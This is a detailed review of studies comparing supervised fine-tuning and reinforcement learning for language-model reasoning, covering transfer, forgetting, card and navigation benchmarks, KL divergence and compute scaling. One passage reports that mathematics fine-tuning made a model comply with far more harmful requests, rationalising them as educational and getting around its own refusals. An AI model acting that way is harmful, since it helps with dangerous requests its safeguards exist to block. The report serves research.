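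But the benchmark scores probably overstate how much reasoning ability the two fine-tuned models lost. Both scored exactly zero on a test that asks for a yes or no. Random guessing would score higher, so they must have failed to answer in the expected form. Both also scored zero on a science test that cut answers off after 4,096 tokens, which could penalise a model that has learned to reason at length.

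The theory depends on strong assumptions. The model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed during training, and the training problems have no similarity to one another, although the proof also works under a weaker condition. To predict scores on a new problem, the theory further assumes that training doesn't affect how well the model carries out a strategy there, which excludes the strategy improvement that Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured. Because Cheng and colleagues did not estimate the similarities between real problems, their formula can fit a gain or a loss on almost any benchmark after the fact, but they haven't used it to predict one.

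The fixed list of strategies is the most restrictive assumption, because it rules out new strategies from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their experiments, but they say that how reinforcement learning might go beyond existing ones is perhaps the most important question they leave open.

The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies. Training in their logic-circuit experiment required two shortcuts, and the trained model used them correctly in all 42 test circuits that called for them, even though the variable names were new. It had therefore learned general operations, which the fine-tuned starting model rarely or never used. The model built each shortcut by merging steps it had learned separately. A theory in which training only chooses from a fixed list of strategies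 doesn't explain this merging, although each shortcut could still be described as a very unlikely item on the original list.

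## Card games and street navigation: does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Cheng and colleagues argue in their theory of strategy choice that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions may teach a model to rely on one method and neglect others. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which became a slogan. They trained the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images at test time. RL improved performance on the changed tasks, while SFT made it worse. Later experiments reproduced the result but showed that it depends heavily on the fine-tuning data.

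### Making 24 from four cards

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24 and uses each card's number exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the changed version they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these face cards. The prompt states which rule applies.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, solve one hand under both rules. The cards are an ace (1), a 3, a 6 and a king:

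| The king counts as | Solution |
|---|---|
| 10 | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 |
| 13 | (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 |

Putting 13 into the first formula gives 33, so the new rule requires a different formula. If an answer is wrong, a checker reports this to the model, which tries again. The hand counts as solved if any of five attempts is right.

### Following directions through a city

The navigation task uses V-IRL, a simulator built from real street views. The model reads instructions such as "turn left to face east" and "move forward until you reach the next intersection", with landmarks along the way, and chooses one action at a time. During training it names compass directions, such as northwest. In the changed version it chooses from left, right, slightly left and slightly right.

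Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance while keeping the original rules. They trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them on 18 routes in nine cities.

### Scores at equal computing cost

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on correct answers, then continued training from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning using PPO.

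| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation by text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation by images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

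The scores for new directions count single steps, while those for other cities count complete routes. In other cities, reinforcement learning raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14 out of 18, a large gain, while SFT lowered it by only one route, to 2.

Chu and colleagues show in-distribution scores only as curves. With images of cards, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning even under the training rule, and none of ten further SFT runs with other settings scored above 30 per cent. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for a later rerun of the text version with a smaller Llama model. Under the training rule, the model scored 71 per cent after SFT and 92 per cent after reinforcement learning.

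The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent in navigation probably overstates what the model lost. Moving forward and stopping are the same actions in both versions, but the routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn, and a route ends after two failed tries at a step. A model that answers "northwest" instead of "slightly left" would fail at the first step and never reach the steps it could get right.

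Both methods had the same computing budget. With N parameters, D₀ tokens of training for the starting model and D tokens afterwards, Chu and colleagues estimate the cost as

SFT: 6N(D₀ + D)

RL: 6N(D₀ + D) + 2NλD

The last term is the compute used to sample attempts, and λ is about 6 for the cards and 5.1 for navigation. Each additional token therefore takes 18N of compute in reinforcement learning on the cards but 6N in SFT. With the same compute, the SFT runs trained on about three times as many tokens, which gave them more opportunity to overfit to a narrow task.

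The gain from reinforcement learning in the card game also depended on repeated attempts. The model's score under the new rule rose by 0.5 points when it had one attempt per hand, compared with 6.0 points when it had ten. Part of what it learned may have been how to use the checker's feedback. The main SFT runs did not train this skill, but a separate SFT run that included failed attempts and feedback in the prompts also lost accuracy under the new rule.

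### Why fine-tuning still had to come first

Every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed without the initial SFT. The original Llama model gave long, unstructured replies, including one Python program to search for a formula, so the checker could not extract an answer to reward. Chu and colleagues note that this depends on the model, since DeepSeek had managed without SFT.

Chu and colleagues also started one reinforcement learning run from a navigation model that had received too much SFT and got fewer than 1 per cent of steps right with the new directions, and the model did not recover. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of continuing training after a moderate amount of SFT.

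### Three questions in one slogan

The slogan combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the model learns a skill that transfers to other tasks, whether it follows a new rule stated in the prompt, and whether it keeps its earlier abilities.

In text navigation, the starting model already handled the new directions well, so the collapse after SFT reflects a loss of existing abilities and rule-following. The card game is a better test of learning a new skill because the starting model was weak at it, but reinforcement learning improved performance there by only 3.5 points. The evidence that SFT can harm a model is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a skill that transfers.

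### Following a changed rule

Lin and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned models had learned to ignore the rule. The training prompts always said that face cards count as 10, so a model could do well without using that sentence. To test this, they stated a new rule in the prompts but scored the answers by the old one. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 68 per cent, almost as high as on the ordinary game, so it could still play, but only by the old rule. A fine-tuned Qwen model scored 1 per cent on the same test, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

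They then varied the value of face cards during training, added chains of thought to the solutions, or did both. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | All count as 5 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| SFT with chains of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT with both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% |
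| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Varying the rule was enough when face cards counted as 5, but not when they counted as 11 to 13, which also requires arithmetic with numbers that did not appear in training. When Lin and colleagues kept the original rule but included a number from 14 to 19 in each hand, the models trained on answers alone scored at most 4 per cent. Chu and colleagues' test therefore combined a changed rule with harder arithmetic, and their SFT examples contained no chain of thought that could have helped with either.

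Their prompts may have added another difficulty. The examples they print for the new rule give the new values at the top, but the answer template below still says that face cards count as 10. If the models received this text, their instructions were contradictory. The prompt template Lin and colleagues print uses the same rule in both places.

A related test used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is closer to the navigation task. Models fine-tuned with the moves up, down, left and right scored zero when the prompt renamed the moves. Models fine-tuned with varied names scored between 84 and 92 per cent on names not used in training.

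These results show that the SFT objective doesn't in itself prevent a model from following a new rule. They don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the SFT models learned from the chains of thought of a Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same games. Reinforcement learning also kept one clear advantage. With it, Llama solved 37 per cent of five-card hands, compared with 23 per cent for the best SFT version. Training on written steps doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the model that He and colleagues fine-tuned on step-by-step examples did poorly on longer data-structure problems.

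### Acquiring a skill that transfers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, varied the length of training, the data and the model. Most of their experiments used pretrained models and 20,480 mathematics problems, with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. They then tested the models on other subjects, including programming and science (GPQA-Diamond). Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-14B-Base got worse before it got better:

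| Stage of training | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval (exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Step 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| Step 80, after one pass through the data | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Step 640, after eight passes | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

A researcher who stopped after one pass would have seen a large gain in mathematics, small gains elsewhere and worse instruction-following. Unfinished answers probably caused part of the early dip. At step 20, the average MATH500 answer had grown from 1,100 to 22,700 tokens, so many answers must have come close to the limit of 32,768. By the end, the average had fallen to 5,300.

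Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass through 20,000. But with twice the learning rate, no decay and 16 passes, scores eventually fell as training continued, even in mathematics.

The content of the solutions mattered at least as much:

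| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, full chain of thought | 95.1% | 55.1% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory part | 82.4% | 40.3% |
| The same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% |
| Countdown, full chain of thought | 91.5% | 43.8% |

Countdown is very similar to Chu and colleagues' card game, yet SFT on it improved both mathematics and programming. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake, which appear repeatedly in the long solutions.

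A model has to be capable enough to pick up these habits. After the same mathematics training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 58.9 to 56.2 per cent on MATH500 and from 9.1 to 7.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. Size alone didn't decide the outcome. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but started from much lower scores, and it gained less than a point on MATH500 from training on Countdown.

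Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while the better GRPO run scored 19.7 per cent. The comparison is unfair because SFT used solutions from a stronger model and the two methods used different amounts of compute. The GRPO runs also look weak, because Cheng and colleagues reached 33.5 per cent from the same base model in only 200 steps. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general.

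With vision-language models, whether SFT or reinforcement learning works better seems to depend on the model's strength and the amount of data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen models on picture-based reasoning problems from a common source. SFT beat GRPO by about 2 points on the three weaker models, which often produced no correct answers for GRPO to reward. On the strongest model, GRPO led SFT by 0.6 points and DAPO led it by 2.4. SFT on 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO on 20,000, but GRPO kept improving with more data while SFT levelled off or declined slightly.

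The tenfold difference depends partly on what counts as an example, because each SFT example also included a full, checked solution from a Qwen model with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The comparison is useful to someone who already has good solutions, but it doesn't show that a model learns ten times as much through SFT from the same information.

SFT on picture problems also transferred somewhat better than GRPO to three text-only benchmarks, although GRPO after SFT did as well or better. In some of Yu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on We-Math, a separate mathematics benchmark, levelled off and then fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore overfit too, although starting with SFT reduced the problem.

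### Keeping old abilities

Jin and colleagues repeated the card game and tested the model throughout SFT. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it rarely beat the early peak. On this evidence, Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning looks better partly because their SFT went on too long. A developer might still struggle to stop at the right time, because the training and test losses under the original rule did not reveal the decline.

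One likely cause of the decline is that SFT lowers the probability of correct solutions that differ from the training example. The hand with the ace, 3, 6 and king can also make 24 as (10 × 3) − (6 × 1), but SFT makes this formula less likely if the training example divides by 1 instead.

Even successful SFT can damage other abilities. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests before and after mathematics training. Qwen3-14B-Base fully answered 20.0 per cent of them before training, 53.7 per cent after training on long chains of thought, and 23.3 per cent after training on the same solutions without the exploratory part. The model often justified answering, for example by describing the request as educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to look for a way around any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse.

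Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the examples it learns from. They sampled eight answers to each training question. GRPO in effect skips the questions that the model always or never got right, while SFT trains on all of them. Most of their tests involved naming or locating objects in pictures, which requires little reasoning.

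When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on questions it had always got wrong, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by 7.1 points, but accuracy on drawings and other artistic images fell by 14.1. Training on questions it sometimes got right improved both. They then compared full training runs on four out-of-distribution tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on all questions | 57.6% |
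| GRPO on all questions | 59.5% |
| SFT on questions the model sometimes got right | 60.4% |
| SFT on all but the questions it always got wrong | 61.1% |

(The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

Filtering the data was therefore enough to remove GRPO's advantage in this comparison, where the runs updated only a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues updated all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO still scored higher on the artistic images, with 50.6 per cent against 45.0 per cent for filtered SFT.

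The two vision-language studies reach different conclusions about which method generalises better, but their findings are consistent on what makes SFT less harmful. Yu and colleagues found that the model kept its old abilities better when the solutions came from the same family of models, and Lu and colleagues found the same when they removed questions the model always failed. In both cases, the training examples were closer to what the model already produced. But the filter also removes the questions from which the model has most to learn. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, leaving out the hardest questions lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.7 to 91.4 per cent.

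## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Developers often run reinforcement learning on mathematics because a program can check the answers, but most people use language models for other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* The gains carried over after reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems damaged several other abilities. Hou and colleagues later objected that SFT usually gets far less data in such comparisons. With equal amounts of data, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning, but only when most of the data came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved.

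### A survey of existing models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks. One group was mathematics. Another required reasoning in programming, science, medicine and planning. The third required little reasoning, for example following exact instructions or answering questions about a text. They measured transfer relative to the improvement in mathematics:

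relative gain = average over a group's benchmarks of (score after − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × relative gain in the group / relative gain in mathematics

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50 per cent on average and its scores in another group of tasks rise by 10 per cent, its index for that group is 20. On tasks that require little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models that Huan and colleagues list, ranging from −3 to −166. It was positive for five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning, and −7 for the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B.

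However, all six reinforcement learning models started from purely pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones. A pretrained model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form, whereas an instruction-tuned model already has that skill and can lose it. For one pair of models that shared a starting model and a source of problems, the index was 39 after reinforcement learning and −57 after SFT.

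### The same problems with two kinds of training

For a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, using a reward based only on whether the answer was correct.

| Benchmark group (average score) | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
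|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Some of these changes can't be changes in reasoning. On HaluEval, where a model must tell factual statements from made-up ones, the SFT model scored 2.3 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so most of its answers must have been in a form that the grader didn't accept. Both trained models gained more than 50 points on ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7 per cent. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3 per cent for the same base model, so the low starting score is probably due to the test set-up.

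Because the index uses relative gains, a single test can dominate it, and ACPBench accounts for almost 90 per cent of the reinforcement learning model's transfer to other reasoning. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there inflates the result. A third copy of the model, fine-tuned on short solutions, got an index of 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 after reinforcement learning, mainly because the fine-tuned copy had barely improved at mathematics.

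The programming scores are harder to dismiss, rising from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent after reinforcement learning and falling to 21.9 per cent after SFT. But the SFT run may have ended too early, after one and a half passes through the data. In Ren and colleagues' similar run on the same base model, instruction-following needed more than one pass to recover. Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer well either, and Cheng and colleagues found mixed results on problems from the same collection.

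The two methods also used very different amounts of data. The reinforcement learning run took 140 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.15 million attempts in total. The SFT run had one solution per problem.

### Three ways of matching the data

Hou and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning with as much data as reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on about 17,400 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem in reinforcement learning. This training raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve general reasoning benchmarks.

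For SFT, they first used one correct solution per problem, written either by the stronger Qwen3-14B or by the model they had just trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions matched reinforcement learning in mathematics, with averages of 50.3 and 51.3. On general reasoning they reached only 34.9 and 38.7. Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to the reinforcement learning run in three other ways:

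| What the SFT data match | Number of examples | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better than with one solution for every problem |
| Correct attempts at each problem | About 39,000 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
| All attempts at each problem, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | 43.7, compared with 43.8 for reinforcement learning |

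The smallest dataset gave better results than the original, despite having about a third fewer examples. Hou and colleagues suggest that problems the model can't yet solve may harm generalisation. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found when they filtered such questions out of picture tasks.

The larger datasets also required more computation, so Hou and colleagues ran a control. They trained on the 39,000 correct solutions three times, which took nearly as much computation as one pass through the full 138,000 examples. General reasoning was worse than with the full dataset. It also fell when they used fewer of the eight attempts per problem and repeated them to make up the difference. The number of different solutions therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training.

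It is surprising that wrong solutions helped, because SFT trains the model to copy them as if they were right, and they made up 71 per cent of the largest dataset. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade samples of the wrong solutions, and the models rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91 and 82 per cent of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones gave a general reasoning average of 43.4, which was no improvement. The model may be learning mostly from how the solutions set out their working, which is much the same whether or not the final answer is right.

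### Who writes the solutions

The results depended on which model wrote the solutions as well as on the quantity of data. With the full 138,000 examples, SFT on solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 43.7 on general reasoning, but SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions reached only 36.7. The model trained with reinforcement learning was weaker than Qwen3-14B, but its solutions were better training data, probably because it had started as the same model as the student and wrote in a similar way.

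Mixing the two sources helped a little. With one solution per problem, the best mix took 70 per cent from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 30 per cent from Qwen3-14B, and scored 40.1. With the full budget, a mix of 90 and 10 per cent scored 44.4, against 43.8 for reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning. But each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which excludes variation between training runs, so the difference is only about one standard error. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mix was half and half and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for reinforcement learning. It is safer to treat both comparisons as ties.

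SFT still depends on reinforcement learning here, because reinforcement learning has to produce the solutions that SFT copies. With only Qwen3-14B's solutions, SFT would have improved Qwen2.5-7B by about 3 points, compared with 10 for reinforcement learning. But if a model can get nearly all of the transferred benefit by copying text, then that benefit lies in the solutions that reinforcement learning leads to, and the algorithm itself isn't needed to pass it on.

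### Answers that the grader can't read

The scores on two of the twelve general benchmarks look suspicious. MMLU-Pro has questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each. SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem lowered the score to 1.1 per cent, and to 0.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test. A model with no knowledge would get about 10 per cent by guessing, so the problem is probably the form of the answers. The training solutions were all for mathematics problems, which don't ask for the letter of an option.

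These two tests account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points that separate this model from the one trained with reinforcement learning. Leaving them out changes the comparison considerably:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All twelve benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the reinforcement learning model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
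| SFT, 70/30 mix | 40.1 | 44.5 |

On the other ten benchmarks, SFT with a single solution per problem comes close to reinforcement learning, and the 70/30 mix almost equals it. The 138,000 examples may therefore be needed largely to keep the model answering multiple-choice questions properly. That is useful to users, but it isn't what people usually mean by generalisation in reasoning.

The same doubt applies to the gain from reinforcement learning. The two MMLU-Pro tests, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard account for 8.8 of the 10 points gained. The evaluation put every question into a chat format, and the pretrained model scored only 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on the other eight tests rose by an average of 1.7 points. The largest increase among them was on graduate-level science questions, from 22.7 to 30.3 per cent. Regrading the saved answers with a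 more lenient program would show how much of the transfer is real.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues instead propose that more data helps because larger datasets contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138 methods, from unit conversion to generating functions. A few are very common and many are rare. The data from the model trained with reinforcement learning covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight.

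This increase follows partly from how coverage is defined. A method counts as covered only if it appears at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large will cover more methods even if their proportions stay the same.

Another training set contained only solutions that used the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on it used rare methods 455 times and was right in 40 of those cases. The model trained on ordinary data used them 550 times and was right in 108. Uses rose by about a fifth while right answers almost tripled, so the main change was in how often an answer counted as correct. On MMLU-Pro+, correct uses quadrupled from 21 to 84, while total uses rose by 37 per cent. These are the two tests on which models often seem to answer in the wrong form, so they are poor measures of whether rare methods help. The experiment does show that a model uses rare methods more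 often after training on them.

A theoretical result from Hou and colleagues supports the explanation in a much simpler setting. They analyse a one-layer model in which each question has K valid methods and a new problem can be solved by only one of them. After SFT, the model handles a method almost perfectly if it makes up at least 1/log K of the training examples, but is right at most half the time if the method's share is 1/K or less. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22 and 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model handles every method well, because the training rewards all of them equally.

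However, the proof assumes that reinforcement learning maximises the exact average reward, so the model doesn't need to find rare methods by sampling. In practice, sampling may miss these methods, and Cheng and colleagues found that their model used fewer methods per question after reinforcement learning.

### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own samples

The same benchmarks often measure two separate things, whether a model retains its old abilities and whether its new ones extend to other subjects. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied the loss of old abilities directly in *RL's Razor*. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran both reinforcement learning and SFT with many settings, and compared models that had reached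 the same score on the new task. Scores on unrelated older tasks were nearly unchanged after reinforcement learning but fell after SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. At each step the model samples answers that it already considers fairly likely, and the update moves probability among them. SFT pulls the model towards the text in the dataset, however unlikely that text was to begin with. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the distance between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task:

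KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum is over all possible answers y to a prompt x, and is averaged over prompts. The distance is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when training makes a formerly common answer rare.

They tested the idea on a toy problem with a very small neural network. The network looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even if the picture is even, or odd if the picture is odd. A picture of a 4 therefore has five right answers. Reinforcement learning rewards all five, while SFT uses labels from one arbitrary choice among the valid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the labels say 8 for this picture, and that both methods reach 90 per cent accuracy:

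| Answer to a picture of a 4 | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 67.5% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 22.5% | 89% |
| An odd digit | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

Reinforcement learning keeps the two right answers in their original proportions, while SFT has to suppress the one that the network used to produce more often. The two methods are equally accurate, but SFT moves the network more than twice as far from its starting point.

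The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of this it forgot. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever method or set of labels they used, and the curve explained 96 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experiment changed the divergence while keeping the training method the same.

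In the language models, the curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their measurements, but other causes of forgetting could also weaken the link. KL divergence on the new task is still a useful warning sign for developers, because they can measure it without listing everything the model could do before.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved models less far from the base model than SFT did. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT on short solutions. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.019 and 0.283. They also asked the models to write an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. The model fine-tuned on long solutions produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 after reinforcement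 learning. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", because the model had carried over the deliberation it learned on mathematics problems. The count also partly reflects the length of its answer.

### Fresh samples and failed attempts

Reinforcement learning's smaller loss of old abilities could come from its fresh samples or from its use of failed attempts, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without each feature. A version that used fresh samples but ignored failures stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, so the fresh samples seem to explain the smaller loss. In the grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, however, a model that learned only from its successes picked up invalid shortcuts. Failures may therefore matter more for learning a task well than for keeping old abilities.

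Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently reached the same conclusion about samples. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or the Countdown puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on safety. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases.

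In their experiments, SFT on the starting model's own correct solutions (rejection fine-tuning) also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the new task. This seems to contradict the explanation, since no text could be closer to the starting model. The likely reason is that the solutions stay fixed while training changes the model, so they no longer match what it would write. When Chen and colleagues generated new solutions before each pass through the data, forgetting fell substantially, and this required less computation than sampling at every step.

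The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. With a rate ten times lower, a model trained with SFT on its own solutions forgot less but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning, which may have added to the forgetting in their comparison.

Theory had suggested the opposite result. SFT might be expected to preserve old behaviour better because it minimises a form of KL divergence that penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. If the model is a single curve, it has to leave the old position to reach the new one, and it loses 64 per cent of its overlap with the old curve under SFT and 70 per cent under reinforcement learning. If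 the model has two curves, reinforcement learning moves one and leaves the other largely intact, while SFT reduces the overlap by 12 points. A language model has many separate behaviours, so the second case is probably closer to reality, but this is still an analogy.

A preference for solutions close to the original model is also to be expected if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities. This preference protects what the model already knows, but makes it unlikely to adopt a very different method when a familiar one earns the reward.

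### What changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the same contrast in a model's internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, once by SFT and once by reinforcement learning. They then used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a separate weight for each model:

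specificity = weight in trained model / (weight in base model + weight in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A value near 1 means the feature is new in the trained model, and a value near 0 means training has removed it.

Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and removed a fair number, while reinforcement learning did little of either. The features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and stayed, whereas the leading features in reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training. As in the other studies, the SFT data came from a teacher, so the new features may reflect the teacher's writing more than the training method. Applying the tool to a model fine-tuned on solutions from its own RL-trained version would separate these two explanations.

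Shi and colleagues also searched for features behind the transfer to other subjects. On five tests of science, medicine and common sense, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on all five tests, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Switching these features off made the reinforcement learning models fail 14 to 46 per cent of those questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers.

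They conclude that the base model already has the knowledge but doesn't naturally use it. The evidence for these particular features is mixed. All five tests are multiple-choice, so if turning up a feature only made the model choose at random among the four options, about a quarter of its wrong answers would become right. Several of the gains are no larger than that, although the biggest are well above it. Turning up randomly chosen features would give a proper baseline.

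The features might also have more to do with choosing an option than with reasoning. Before training, the smaller model scored 20.1 per cent on a common-sense test with five options, about what guessing would achieve, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 50.5 per cent. The larger model could already take the test, scoring 77.6 per cent before training. Reinforcement learning left its score almost unchanged at 76.1 per cent, whereas SFT reduced it to 30.1 per cent.

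## How reward levels off as training compute grows

Most of the experiments above compare a model before and after a training run of fixed length, so they can't show what a longer run would have added. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) for runs with different training recipes. They fitted a curve to each run and estimated the level at which it would flatten. That level varied a good deal with the recipe, even for the same model and problems.

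### The curve and its symbols

Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters that Khatri and colleagues had first fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They then trained it with variants of GRPO on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 of them aside for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. Average accuracy on these attempts, R, follows the curve

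R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)ᴮ)

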